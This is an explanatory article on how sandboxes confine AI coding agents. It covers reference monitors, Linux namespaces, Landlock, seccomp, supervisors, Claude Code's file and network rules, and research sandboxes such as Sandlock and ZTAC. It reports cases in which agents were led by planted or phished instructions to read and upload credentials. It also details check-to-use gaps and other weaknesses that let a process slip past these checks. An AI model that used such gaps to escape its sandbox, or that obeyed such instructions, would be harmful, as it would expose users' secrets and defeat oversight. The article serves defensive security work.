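# Sandboxing AI processes: how an enforcement layer denies access to outside resources

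## What a sandbox is and what it has to guarantee

A sandbox is an environment in which a running program can use only the resources that a set of rules grants it. Browsers run web pages in sandboxes, phones run apps in them, and companies that build AI agents now run the agents' commands in them too. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands and tool calls the model writes. A program in a sandbox may contain the exact address of a file or server outside, and may try to reach it. The enforcement layer blocks such attempts. It is the software or hardware that receives the program's requests and allows or refuses each one.

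### A command that asks for a key

Suppose a developer is using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a project folder on a laptop. A file outside that folder, in their home directory, holds a private key, and anyone with a copy of the key can log in to the servers at the developer's company. During a task, the model writes a shell command (a line of text naming a program to run) that would print the key file.

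The text does nothing until Claude Code starts a process to run it. A process is a running program together with its memory and the permissions the operating system has given it. The process cannot read the disk directly. Only the kernel can, which is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and the network. To read a file, the process must first make a system call, a request to the kernel that specifies the file's path and the operation, in this case opening the file for reading. The kernel follows the path through each directory, checks whether the process is allowed access, and returns either a reference through which the process can read the file or an error. Files, network connections and devices are all resources, and the policy is the set of rules stating which operations are allowed on which resources.

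By default, Claude Code's sandbox would not refuse this request. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the manual page for the feature, a sandboxed command can write only inside the project folder but can read nearly the whole computer, presumably because ordinary development tools need files from all over it. To block the request, the developer has to add a rule. The manual's sample policy denies reading anywhere in the home directory and then re-allows the current folder, written as a single dot. In the project's own settings file, the dot means the project folder. In the developer's personal settings file, it means Claude Code's configuration folder, so the same policy stops the agent from reading the project. Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent, also has rules that make chosen files unreadable, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends them for local secrets.

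### Name, intention and authority

Three things are easy to confuse in this example: knowledge of the key file's name, the intention behind the command, and the authority to carry it out. The model can almost certainly produce the file's name, since such keys are stored in standard places that public documentation describes. The command may have come from the developer's request, from instructions planted in a web page the agent had read, or from a mistake the model made while fixing a login error. Authority is what the operating system permits this process to do, and a sandbox acts only on that.

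The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* gives the standard formal model, an access matrix due to the computer scientist Butler Lampson. The model has a set of subjects *S* (processes, users), a set of objects *O* (files, connections, other processes) and a set of operations *OP*. The policy is a function ops(*s*, *o*) ⊆ *OP*, which gives the operations that subject *s* may perform on object *o*. A request by *s* to perform *op* on *o* succeeds if *op* is in ops(*s*, *o*) and fails otherwise. The decision does not depend on how *s* obtained the name of *o* or on the reason for the request.

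Without a sandbox, the agent's command runs with the developer's authority, so it can read the key just as the developer can. A sandbox gives the command its own row in the matrix, with fewer permissions. Some sandboxes also give the process a file system in which the key does not appear. This changes what the key's path leads to from inside the process, but the path itself remains in the model's text.

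### What is inside the sandbox when an agent is

A sandbox contains the processes that run an AI model's commands. The model itself usually runs on a server elsewhere. Its output goes to a control program called the harness, which picks out the commands, starts processes to run them, and returns the results to the model as text.

The UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, Inspect, is built to run outside the sandbox and send commands into it at the model's request, as UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. A single action can be split between the two environments. According to *Sandboxing*, the framework's documentation, the tool call executes in the main process, while the shell command it triggers executes in the isolated environment.

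Anthropic later adopted a similar arrangement for its hosted agents. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which the harness, session log, model-written code and access tokens all shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. An attacker who managed to steer the model only had to get it to look for the tokens inside the container. The engineers moved the harness out and made sure that code in the sandbox could never reach the tokens. For some services, a vault outside the sandbox holds the tokens, and a proxy fetches the right one when a call needs it. This protects the tokens better than keeping them within reach and relying on a rule to deny access.

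On a laptop the division is messier. Claude Code has several ways of touching the machine, and the sandbox covers one of them:

| Part of the agent | Where it runs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Remote servers | Nothing on the laptop |
| The program that starts commands | The laptop, outside the sandbox | The developer's own account |
| Built-in tools for reading and editing files | The laptop, outside the sandbox | Claude Code's permission rules |
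| Shell commands and every process they start | The laptop, inside the sandbox | The sandbox policy, through the operating system |
| Screen control | The developer's actual desktop | A permission prompt for each app |

Under the fourth row, if the command runs a script and the script starts a package installer, the installer is a child process and inherits the same limits. Codex works the same way. Under the third row, the model could request the key file through the built-in reading tool, and the sandbox would not apply. In Claude Code, however, one rule can cover both the reading tool and commands because, as Anthropic notes, paths from the permission rules are also added to the sandbox's configuration.

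Because the model runs elsewhere, whatever a command prints leaves the laptop and goes to the model as a normal part of the work. If the key is already in the model's text, for example because someone pasted it into the conversation, the kernel can't protect it by refusing to open the file.

### The reference monitor

The requirements that computer scientists still use to decide whether an enforcement layer can be relied on come from the US Air Force. In the early 1970s, the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. The usual defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did little to stop a legitimate user's program from looking for other people's data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's findings on the problem. The findings centred on the reference monitor,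 a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, preferred the phrase "malicious user" because it avoided futile arguments over motives, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled clerk call for the same defence. The phrase also suits AI agents, because nobody has to settle whether a model "meant" to read the key.

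Anderson set three requirements.

**The check must always happen.** If a process can reach the file without passing the check, the policy does not protect the file. Anderson added that any program for which the check is suspended becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself meet the other two requirements. By default, when Claude Code's sandbox cannot start (because a component is missing, for instance), the agent shows a warning and runs the commands without it; a setting makes the agent stop instead. A process can also get around the check if it applies to a file's name rather than to the file itself. *Access Control Fundamentals* points out that the name can come to refer to a different file after the check and before the file is opened, which is why Linux places its checks deep inside the kernel, at the point where the kernel has identified the actual file.

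**The mechanism must be tamperproof.** A process that can alter the check or the policy it enforces can give itself access to resources the sandbox is meant to deny.

**The mechanism must be small enough to verify.** Anderson wanted it to be small enough to analyze and test completely. Otherwise, nobody knows whether the first two properties hold.

Anderson's worked example was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the operating system GCOS III. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But to read or write a file, the program had to call on the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off while acting on the user's behalf, so the check did not always happen. If the supervisor itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000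 instructions, too many to analyse completely. The system was also open to tampering, since several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded. Anderson thought similar criticism applied to every commercial system of the day. *Access Control Fundamentals* reaches much the same verdict on later systems, because verifying a large body of code against many properties at once looks intractable.

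The same report contains a warning about evidence that people still ignore. Teams of hired attackers can show that a system is insecure. If they fail, Anderson argued, the only thing anyone can state is that its security is unknown, because the result depends on how good the team was. (At that date, no such team known to the panel had failed.)

A layer can meet all three requirements and still let a process read the key file. Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* stresses that the concept doesn't judge whether a policy is appropriate. Under Claude Code's default read rules, a flawless monitor would allow the request for the key file because the rules permit it. Anderson also left establishing who each user is, physical security, protected communication lines, and working hardware outside the concept, and assumed that someone else had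 dealt with them.

### The trusted computing base

Any sandbox's guarantee depends on certain parts working correctly. Together, those parts are called the trusted computing base. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy.

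Wagner's *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems* defines a trusted component as one that can violate the security goals if it misbehaves. "Trusted" therefore means that security depends on the component, though the word misleads people because it sounds like praise. Each component added to the trusted computing base is another that could break the system's security if it fails.

In the laptop example, the trusted computing base includes the processor, the kernel, the operating system's sandboxing tool, the part of Claude Code that starts each command inside the sandbox, and the file that holds the policy. It also includes any program that can modify one of these. *Access Control Fundamentals* gives the example of a reliable administrator who edits the policy with an unreliable text editor, and this example applies to most developers' machines.

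A sandbox's guarantees should not depend on trusting the model, which is most of the point of sandboxing an agent. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to a user on a shared computer whom others can trick into running almost anything, and the agent's control software to the kernel. The control software must therefore enforce its policy whatever the model writes. They found that current designs often fall short. In all four agents they examined, the code controlling file access ran at the same privilege level as the code processing input, which the tamperproof requirement rules out.

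### Refusals and tendencies

Developers have other ways of keeping an agent away from a key file, and all of them help, but none takes away the process's authority to read the file. Training the model to decline requests for the file, or instructing it to leave credentials alone, makes it less likely to write a command that reads the file. Having a classifier (a second model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) inspect each command, or asking the user to approve it, depends on the classifier or the user correctly judging what the command would do.

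A low success rate per attempt protects less against an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results from a benchmark of attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions. Single attempts succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model about 0.1% of the time, but the figure rose to 5 to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

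Human approval does much worse. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. In an experiment reported there, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one plainly dangerous command during a coding session. They caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. A classifier that blocks commands is a borderline case, since it does refuse things, but it decides by estimating what a command means, and Anthropic states that it does not eliminate risk.

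An internal test at Anthropic in February 2026 shows the limits of such estimates. A researcher playing the attacker sent an employee what looked like a routine request from a colleague, and the employee started Claude Code with the instructions it contained. Among ordinary setup steps, the instructions included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending the contents to an outside address. The agent did this in 24 of 25 runs with the same instructions.

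Anthropic says its model-level defences check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. A classifier therefore had nothing anomalous to find. The company adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. I think this is the important part of the result.

A better judge of intentions would have had little evidence to work with, because the intention behind the typed request appeared legitimate from the request alone.

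The figure comes from one set of instructions repeated 25 times, so it doesn't estimate how often phishing works on agents in general. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can stop the attack in such a case, through a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach or a network control that blocks the upload whatever the reason for it. The company gives no count of runs with those boundaries in place, so its conclusion rests on how the mechanisms work, which seems reasonable provided the policy covers the file and the destination. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues for having both boundaries, since an agent with open network access can send out any key it can read, and one with unrestricted access to the file system can find a way to the network.

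Pirch and colleagues ran five attacks on protected resources of the host machine, such as stored credentials and the agent's own code, against four agents using the same model. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. None succeeded against Nanobot with its sandbox switched on, while one succeeded against IronClaw and one against NemoClaw. The agents differ in many other ways, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the sandbox alone. In all four agents, one user could extract another user's session data, which Nanobot's sandbox did not cover.

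### What would count as a guarantee

A sandbox's designers want soundness, which means that, under stated assumptions, no run of the contained process breaks the policy. This is a different kind of property from a catch rate of 89% or a failure rate of 24 in 25, which are both frequencies. No number of good runs can establish soundness, because a single bad run is enough to refute it, which is Anderson's point about hired attackers. Soundness is easy to achieve if nothing else matters, since a layer that refuses every request is sound but useless to the developer. The interesting claims therefore concern layers that let real work through.

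A sandbox's guarantee has to specify which processes it covers. The easier case is a fixed process, whose program is settled before anyone states the guarantee, so an analyst can examine both the program and the layer around it. A program that prints a file is fixed in this way. An agent's work as a whole is not, because the model picks its tool calls as it goes. Pirch and colleagues note that the same written skill (a description of how to do a task) can lead to different calls depending on the context and the model. A guarantee for an agent's sandbox therefore has to hold for commands that nobody has written yet. Whether the layer has worked so far is a separate question from which kinds of process the existing proofs cover.

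## How the operating system refuses files and system calls

Every command an AI agent writes has to reach files through the same few system calls, so the operating system can apply one policy to all commands.

### One request to open a file

Take the command that prints the developer's private key, and suppose it runs on Linux. To open the key file, the process makes a system call named `openat`. It places the call's number in one processor register and the arguments in others. One argument is the memory address where the text of the path begins, and another specifies whether the process wants to read or write. Control then passes to the kernel, which works through these steps:

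1. If the process is under a system call filter, the kernel runs the filter on the call's number and raw arguments.
2. The kernel copies the path out of the process's memory and looks it up one directory at a time, starting from the directory that this process has as its root. If part of the path doesn't exist, the process gets an error that most programs print as "No such file or directory". If part of the path is a symbolic link (a small file that contains another path), the kernel follows it.
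3. The lookup ends at an inode, the kernel's record of the file itself. The kernel compares the file's owner and permissions with the user's account, then runs the checks of any extra security modules. If one of these fails, the process gets "Permission denied" or a similar error.
4. If every check passes, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number through which the process can use the open file.

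The kernel checks read and write permission when a process opens a file, not at each later read or write (Salaün 2026, *Landlock*). Files that were already open when the restrictions began therefore stay usable. A program that starts a sandboxed command has to avoid passing it an open file that the policy would refuse.

### A name that leads nowhere

A sandbox can make the lookup in step 2 find nothing. Linux can give a process its own namespaces, which are private views of files, processes or network interfaces in which outside resources have no name. A mount namespace is the view of files, and it contains only directory trees that have been mounted, meaning attached at some point in the view.

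Bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that sets up such views, and several agent sandboxes use it. According to its README, it starts with an empty mount namespace whose root directory exists only in memory, and the caller adds what the command needs. The README's example adds a read-only `/usr` system directory and a few special directories, then starts a shell. The developer's home directory doesn't exist in that shell. If a process tries to open the key by its exact path, the lookup fails at the first missing directory, without any rule that mentions the key.

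The caller still has to choose which views to separate. By default, bubblewrap creates only the mount namespace, according to its manual page, Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*. Private views of processes and the network are optional, and a command started without the network option keeps the user's network access. The agent shell in *Flowsh* (2026) gives every command separate namespaces and mounts only the paths its configuration permits. It also clears inherited environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from whatever started it. These often hold access tokens, which hiding files alone would leave exposed.

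Claude Code also uses bubblewrap on Linux, but the caller chooses which files to mount. By default, Claude Code leaves nearly all the computer's files readable, so a sandboxed process can still read the key at its usual path.

The caller can also mount a directory read-only, so that a process can read the files in it but any attempt to write fails with "Read-only file system". A mount can also substitute a different file at the same path. For example, developers can tell Claude Code to mask a file that holds a password or token. Anthropic explains that on Linux, sandboxed commands then read a copy with a placeholder in place of the secret, and a proxy outside the sandbox puts the real value into permitted requests. On macOS, the same setting blocks the file. Anthropic gives no reason for the difference, but it may be that the macOS sandbox decides whether to allow an operation and has no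 private mounts in which to swap the file.

To stop a command from creating a certain file, Claude Code's Linux sandbox puts an empty read-only placeholder at that path while the command runs, presumably because a mount needs an existing path to cover. If someone kills the session before cleanup, the placeholder remains and can prevent Claude Code from saving its own settings.

Namespaces also expose more of the kernel. An ordinary user can run bubblewrap only with a user namespace, in which a process has an administrator's powers over whatever belongs to that namespace. Those powers let the process call kernel code it couldn't otherwise reach, and a bug in that code could break the isolation. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevent bubblewrap from creating user namespaces, so Anthropic's instructions include a step to allow it.

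### A name that leads to a refusal

The alternative is to let the lookup succeed and refuse the request in step 3. Landlock, a security module in the Linux kernel, does this, and any process can use it to restrict itself without administrator rights. Each file rule specifies a directory and the actions the process may perform on everything beneath it. The ruleset also declares which kinds of action it handles. Landlock refuses those unless a rule allows them, and doesn't restrict any others. If the ruleset allows reading only in `/usr` and the project folder, the request for the key fails with "Permission denied".

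A process under Landlock that gets this error can still find out that the key exists. Salaün lists several system calls that Landlock can't yet restrict, including `stat`, which returns a file's size and dates. This matters little for a key in a standard place, but it could matter for a folder named after a confidential client. In a mount namespace without the home directory, the process would learn nothing about either.

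Landlock's rules can only grant access. A ruleset allows an action on a file if any rule on the path from the root directory to the file allows it, so a rule on a subfolder can't remove access granted by a rule on its parent. This makes it hard to allow access to a whole home directory except the keys, and Salaün recommends granting access to specific directories lower in the tree instead.

Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, follows a profile, which is a list of clauses that allow or deny operations. The last clause that matches a request applies, so a later clause can make an exception to an earlier one. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes ZTAC, a research system for confining coding agents that writes a Seatbelt profile for each program an agent asks to run. The profile first denies everything. It then allows the program to read system libraries, its own tools and the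 project folder, and to write only in the project folder and a temporary one. The program cannot use the network or start other processes. In ZTAC's own policy the first matching rule applies, so ZTAC writes the rules into the profile in reverse order to get the same decisions.

The latest version of Landlock's interface lets a process give up the right to create new namespaces, which blocks access to the extra kernel code that user namespaces expose. The example policy in the Linux 7.2 kernel documentation doesn't include this restriction, so the feature seems to be newer than that release and most machines probably lack it.

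### References instead of names

Under both methods, the process can still request any path, whereas a capability system limits what it can request. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The process starts with the references its creator gives it, and every request must go through one of them. Without a reference to the key file or to a directory containing it, the process can't request the file, even if it has the path. The process therefore holds its own row of Lampson's access matrix.

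Capsicum brought this approach to FreeBSD, an operating system similar in design to Linux. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox whose closest predecessor is Capsicum. Some of the strongest proofs about enforcement layers concern kernels built entirely on capabilities. (Linux uses the word "capabilities" differently, to mean the separate privileges that make up an administrator's power.)

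Linux's file descriptors are close to capabilities. The process holds only a number, and the kernel keeps the table that links each number to an open file, so a process can't gain access by making up a number. One process can also pass a descriptor to another. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock LSM* that Landlock fixes certain rights to a descriptor when a process opens the file. If a sandboxed process may write to a file but not truncate it, and passes the descriptor to an unrestricted helper, the helper can't truncate the file through that descriptor either.

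The rule guards against what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that is induced to use its greater authority on behalf of another. This can easily happen when a sandboxed process is able to give a helper the key's *path*, because the helper may then open the key with its own permissions. A process that can pass on only references can't share access it doesn't already have.

The drawback is that any process holding a reference can use it. A capability system can protect the key only if the process is never given a reference to the key or to a folder containing it, so whoever sets up the process makes the security decision.

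### What a system call filter can see

The filter in step 1 is part of a Linux feature called seccomp. It is a small program that the kernel runs on each system call. Depending on the result, the kernel can let the call through, return an error without running it, kill the process, or pass the call to another process for a decision. If several filters return different results, the kernel follows the most restrictive one.

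According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter can check a system call's number, its raw arguments and a little other information, such as the type of processor. It cannot follow a pointer, which is an argument that gives the address of something in memory. `openat` receives the path as a pointer, so the filter might see the number 140,722,000,000,000 but can't tell whether the text stored at that address is the path of the key or of a harmless project file. The process could even store both paths at the same address at different times. A filter can therefore block the opening of all files, but not of the key file alone.

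Filters work better on other calls, such as the one that creates a socket, an endpoint for communication. Its first argument is a plain number that identifies the kind of socket. A filter can read that number and refuse, for example, the sockets that programs on the same machine use to communicate with each other. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter for this purpose.

The kernel's developers deliberately prevented filters from reading a process's memory. If a filter could read a file path there, another thread of the same process (a line of execution sharing its memory) could change the path after the filter had approved it and before the kernel used it. According to the kernel documentation, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". It is mainly useful for blocking calls that a program doesn't need, which also keeps the program from reaching any bugs in the kernel code that handles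 them.

### Between the check and the use

A filter can pass a system call to another process, called the supervisor, for a decision. The supervisor can read the calling process's memory, which the filter can't, so it can check the path against a policy before approving the call. But if it then tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the path from that memory again, and the path may have changed since the check. For this reason, Arch Linux's *seccomp unotify* manual page describes the feature as "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy".

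This is one case of a gap between check and use, which can occur whenever one component approves a name and another later resolves that name to an object. Commey argues that many of the failures disclosed in coding agents follow this pattern. The name may be a path, the text of a command or the wording of a request that a human approved. The object may be a different file, program or action from the one the check was meant to approve.

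Landlock avoids the gap for files because it checks the inode that the lookup has reached. If a link in the project folder points to the key, the kernel applies the rules for the key's real location, not the link's. ZTAC has to decide outside the kernel, so it uses a broker, a separate program that handles file requests for the agent's process. The process can't open project files itself and must send each request to the broker. The broker works out which file the path leads to, records the file's identity and applies the policy. When it then opens the file, it checks the identity again and stops if it differs.

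Commey tested ZTAC on 74 attacks, including replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents. Two succeeded, both by sending data to a permitted destination, and the broker held another 14 for a person to review. Against a list of allowed tools combined with the kind of command sandbox that deployed agents use, 56 of the 74 succeeded. Commey built the collection around gaps of this kind, so that figure isn't an estimate of how often such sandboxes fail in practice. ZTAC's protection also disrupted some legitimate work. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only four of seven longer workflows. The most useful result may be that seven of the eight flaws Commey found in ZTAC while building it were gaps between a name and an object, even though Commey was looking for that mistake.

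### Why a process cannot loosen its own restrictions

On Linux, the program that launches a command usually creates a new process, which restricts itself and then starts running the command. This is safe only if the command can't undo the restrictions afterwards. Landlock has no operation for removing a ruleset. A process can only add another, and the kernel then allows an action only if every ruleset allows it. Suppose *A* is the set of actions on files that a process may currently perform, and a new ruleset allows the set *L*. Afterwards the process may perform

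*A′* = *A* ∩ *L*, which is always a subset of *A*.

A process can stack up to 16 Landlock rulesets, and a new ruleset cannot restore access that an earlier one denied. Ordinary file permissions still apply, so Landlock never grants access that the user's account lacks.

A process's children and their descendants inherit its Landlock rules and seccomp filters. With Landlock, a thread that restricted itself left the process's other threads unrestricted until the eighth version of the interface added a way to restrict them all at once.

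A restricted process might also try to gain authority by starting another program. Some Linux programs run with the authority of the file's owner, often the administrator, no matter who starts them. An ordinary process must therefore give up the ability to gain privileges this way before it can use Landlock or seccomp. This requirement also protects the privileged programs, which might behave dangerously if a user could start them with some of their system calls blocked.

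Linux also has a debugging interface that lets one process control another. Under Landlock, a restricted process can use this interface to control only processes that have no more file access than it does. Newer versions of Landlock can also block connections to programs outside the sandbox, which might otherwise act on the process's behalf.

### Claude Code's file rules

A process cannot modify the kernel's copy of its policy, but that policy usually comes from a settings file, and the next command's restrictions depend on that file's contents. As Claude Code's rules show, much of a practical file policy protects the policy itself.

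The sandbox is off until a developer or administrator turns it on. Once it is on, shell commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. They still can't write to certain files in those folders, including Claude Code's own settings, the scripts it runs automatically, the startup files that a command shell loads, and parts of the project's version-control data. Anthropic explains that a command that could edit these files could give itself permissions or leave behind code that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. Developers can't exempt individual files from this list without turning off all the file restrictions.

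The rules for reading are much looser. There is no built-in list of forbidden credentials, so a developer has to name each file or folder to protect. When read rules overlap, the one with the narrower path takes precedence, and the manual's sample policy depends on this. A newer setting has a similar effect without path rules. It blocks reads of the home directory and other places that hold user files but keeps the working folders readable.

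These defaults suit a tool meant partly to interrupt people less. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands could run inside the boundary without approval. A stricter default for reading would have protected the key, but it would also break more tools and probably bring back some of those prompts.

### A file policy written as sets

A stricter policy takes only two lines to state. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained a language model by letting it run shell commands, and they needed a sandbox for those commands. Let *P* be the process together with all its descendants, *W* the files in its working folder, and *R* a fixed set of system files that it may read and execute. In this notation, their file policy is

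writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*

reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R*

The first line means that the process writes only to files in *W*, and the second means that it reads only files in *W* or *R*. Su and Wen implement the policy with Landlock, using one rule for the working folder and one for each system path, and remove network access with a separate namespace.

Suppose the working folder is `/home/dev/app` and *R* consists of everything under `/usr`. Three requests then come out as follows:

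| Request | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write `/home/dev/app/report.txt` | Read and write in the working folder | Allowed, because the file is in *W* |
| Write `/usr/bin/git` | Read and execute under `/usr` | Refused, because the file is in *R* but not in *W* |
| Read `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519` | None | Refused, because the file is in neither set |

The last of these is the private key, which the policy doesn't list. The policy refuses access to all unlisted files.

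Whether the implementation matches the two lines depends on what counts as a write. Landlock can't currently restrict changes to a file's permissions or dates, so the first line can only be about a file's contents. Landlock also treats writing and truncation, which cuts a file's contents short, as separate rights, and Su and Wen's printed list of rights omits truncation. If their ruleset doesn't handle truncation, Landlock won't stop a command from emptying a file outside *W* that the user's account can write. If it handles truncation but never grants it, commands can't overwrite existing files inside *W* in the usual way. The printed list may be abbreviated, but the gap is easy to miss because the set notation looks complete. Salaün strongly recommends always treating the two rights together.

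### Sandlock

Sandlock, described in a paper from May 2026, combines Landlock, seccomp filters and a supervisor in one tool. Wang and Zheng designed it for developers' own machines, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute and the user may lack administrator rights. Cong Wang, the lead author, works for Multikernel Technologies, which develops Sandlock.

Sandlock makes each decision at the earliest point where it can be made soundly. Some decisions, such as which folders a command may read and which system calls it may never use, don't depend on what the command does. Sandlock turns these into Landlock rules and seccomp filters before the command starts, and the kernel alone enforces them from then on. Other decisions depend on values known only when the call is made, such as the address a program wants to connect to. The kernel passes those calls to the supervisor, which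 runs outside the sandbox. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can check an operation without leaving a gap between check and use, Sandlock refuses it.

Sandlock also refuses to start if the kernel's version of Landlock is too old. Salaün generally advises the opposite, applying whatever protections the kernel offers. That advice suits an ordinary application that limits itself in case of bugs, because partial protection is better than none. But someone running an agent's commands may be relying on the missing protection, so it makes sense for Sandlock to refuse.

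#### Acting on a copy

Suppose the policy allows connections to a single server. The process calls `connect` with a pointer to the destination address, and the kernel holds the call while the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor reads the address once into its own memory and checks that copy. If the address is allowed, the supervisor duplicates the process's socket and uses the copied address to make the connection itself. The kernel never resumes the original call or rereads the address from the process's memory, so the process can't redirect the connection by changing the address after the check.

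The supervisor can't make every call on a process's behalf. When a process asks to run a new program, that program has to replace the process itself. Sandlock therefore freezes every thread and process that could change the memory holding the call's arguments, reads the arguments, and lets the call continue only while those threads and processes are frozen. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call.

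The agent's control software can use those arguments to tighten the policy partway through a task, for example by cutting off the network once package installation ends and the tests begin. Wang and Zheng warn that the arguments are only a clue, since a hostile program can use any name. Landlock decides in the kernel whether to allow access to a file path, and the supervisor never passes file paths to the control software for approval.

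The supervisor can also redirect a command's writes into a separate layer, leaving the original files untouched. When the command finishes, the user can apply the changes or discard them.

#### Pipelines with different permissions

Private data is hard to protect in a single sandbox when the task also needs a network connection and untrusted text, because instructions hidden in the text could cause the agent to send the data over the network. Sandlock lets a developer split such a task into stages, each with its own policy, and connect them with pipes that carry one stage's output to the next.

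In the paper's example, the first stage can read a folder of private data and prints a file from it. The second stage converts the text to capital letters and has no access to that folder. If someone took over the second stage, they could read the text that came through the pipe but couldn't open any other file in the folder. A developer can also cut off the network for the stage that reads untrusted text.

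Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock limits what each stage can access but not what it writes into the pipe, so a compromised stage can still mislead the next one. They add that the developer has to divide the task sensibly, which Sandlock can't check.

#### Measurements

Wang and Zheng compared Sandlock with Docker, the widely used container system, and with no sandbox, on a computer with a six-core laptop processor. They measured speed under load using Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory.

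| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 260 ms |
| Redis write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 57,000 |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finish | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About 1.5 ms |
| Round trip of a small message when the supervisor handles each send | 0.020 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.019 ms |

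The startup difference matters most for agents. At 30 commands a minute, Docker would spend about eight seconds of every minute starting up, and Sandlock about a fifth of a second. The Redis result is less informative than it seems, because the test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which leave the supervisor with little to do. In the message test, where the supervisor does have work, each round trip took almost three times as long as without a sandbox, though 0.035 milliseconds is negligible compared with a call to a language model.

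Docker is also a convenient comparison, since it does much more than restrict a command. Bubblewrap, which Claude Code already uses, is a closer one. The paper gives startup times of about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and a similar tool, 100 for Firecracker (which runs small virtual machines) and 200 for gVisor (which puts a second kernel in front of the real one), but it doesn't describe how they were measured, so they are best treated as rough indications.

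Wang and Zheng tested the restrictions with ten simple tests, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders and connecting to a server that wasn't on the allowed list. All ten produced the result the policy required. The evaluation didn't include any attempts to break the sandbox, so its resistance to a determined attacker is unknown.

#### What Sandlock leaves out

Sandlock's trusted computing base consists of the kernel, the supervisor and the agent software that launches the commands. Its threat model, the set of attacks it is meant to withstand, excludes kernel flaws, attackers who already have special privileges on the machine, side channels (through which a process infers secrets from things like timing), and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Sandlock limits memory by counting what a process requests through certain system calls, so it misses growth that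 bypasses those calls. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy programs but weaker than the kernel's own limits against hostile ones.

Kernel flaws are the largest exclusion, because every sandboxed command uses the same kernel as the rest of the developer's machine. A serious kernel flaw could disable both Landlock and the seccomp filter at once. For a service that runs code from mutually hostile customers on one computer, Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead.

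## How network access is closed and partly reopened

Even if a process can read the developer's key, it can't send the key to a stranger's server without a network connection. But most coding tasks need some network access, for example to install a package or fetch a project's code. A sandbox therefore usually removes all network access and then adds back one route, to an egress proxy. This is a program outside the sandbox that checks each request against an allowlist of permitted destinations or operations and refuses any that don't match.

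### One route out

On Linux, Claude Code runs a sandboxed command in a separate network namespace that has no connection to the developer's network. The process can still create a socket, but connecting it to an outside address fails with "Network is unreachable". A small relay program carries traffic from the namespace to the proxy. macOS has no network namespaces, so Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

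Environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` give programs the proxy's address. Common tools, including the package installer `npm`, read these variables and send their requests to the proxy. A program that ignores them tries to connect directly and fails. According to Anthropic, plain `ssh` and most database drivers fail this way even when their destination is on the allowlist. Traffic that doesn't use TCP, the protocol used by most web and login connections, can't leave the sandbox.

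This is inconvenient, but it is how the design meets Anderson's requirement that the check always happen. If the variables alone sent traffic to the proxy, any program could skip the check by ignoring them.

Like the built-in file tools, Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox, so the allowlist doesn't apply to it. A developer who wants to block the agent from a site needs a permission rule as well.

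### One request from start to finish

Suppose `npm` needs a file from `registry.npmjs.org`, the public server that stores its packages. With Claude Code's proxy, the request goes through these steps:

1. `npm` connects to the proxy and asks for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
2. The proxy compares the host name and port with its lists of denied and allowed domains. It always refuses a denied host. If the host is on neither list, the proxy either refuses the connection or holds it for a decision, depending on the settings.
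3. If the host is allowed, the proxy looks up its numerical address in DNS, the internet's directory of host names. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as those of the developer's own machine.
4. The proxy connects to the address it found and relays data in both directions. If it has refused the request, `npm` gets an error with the code 403, which means "forbidden".

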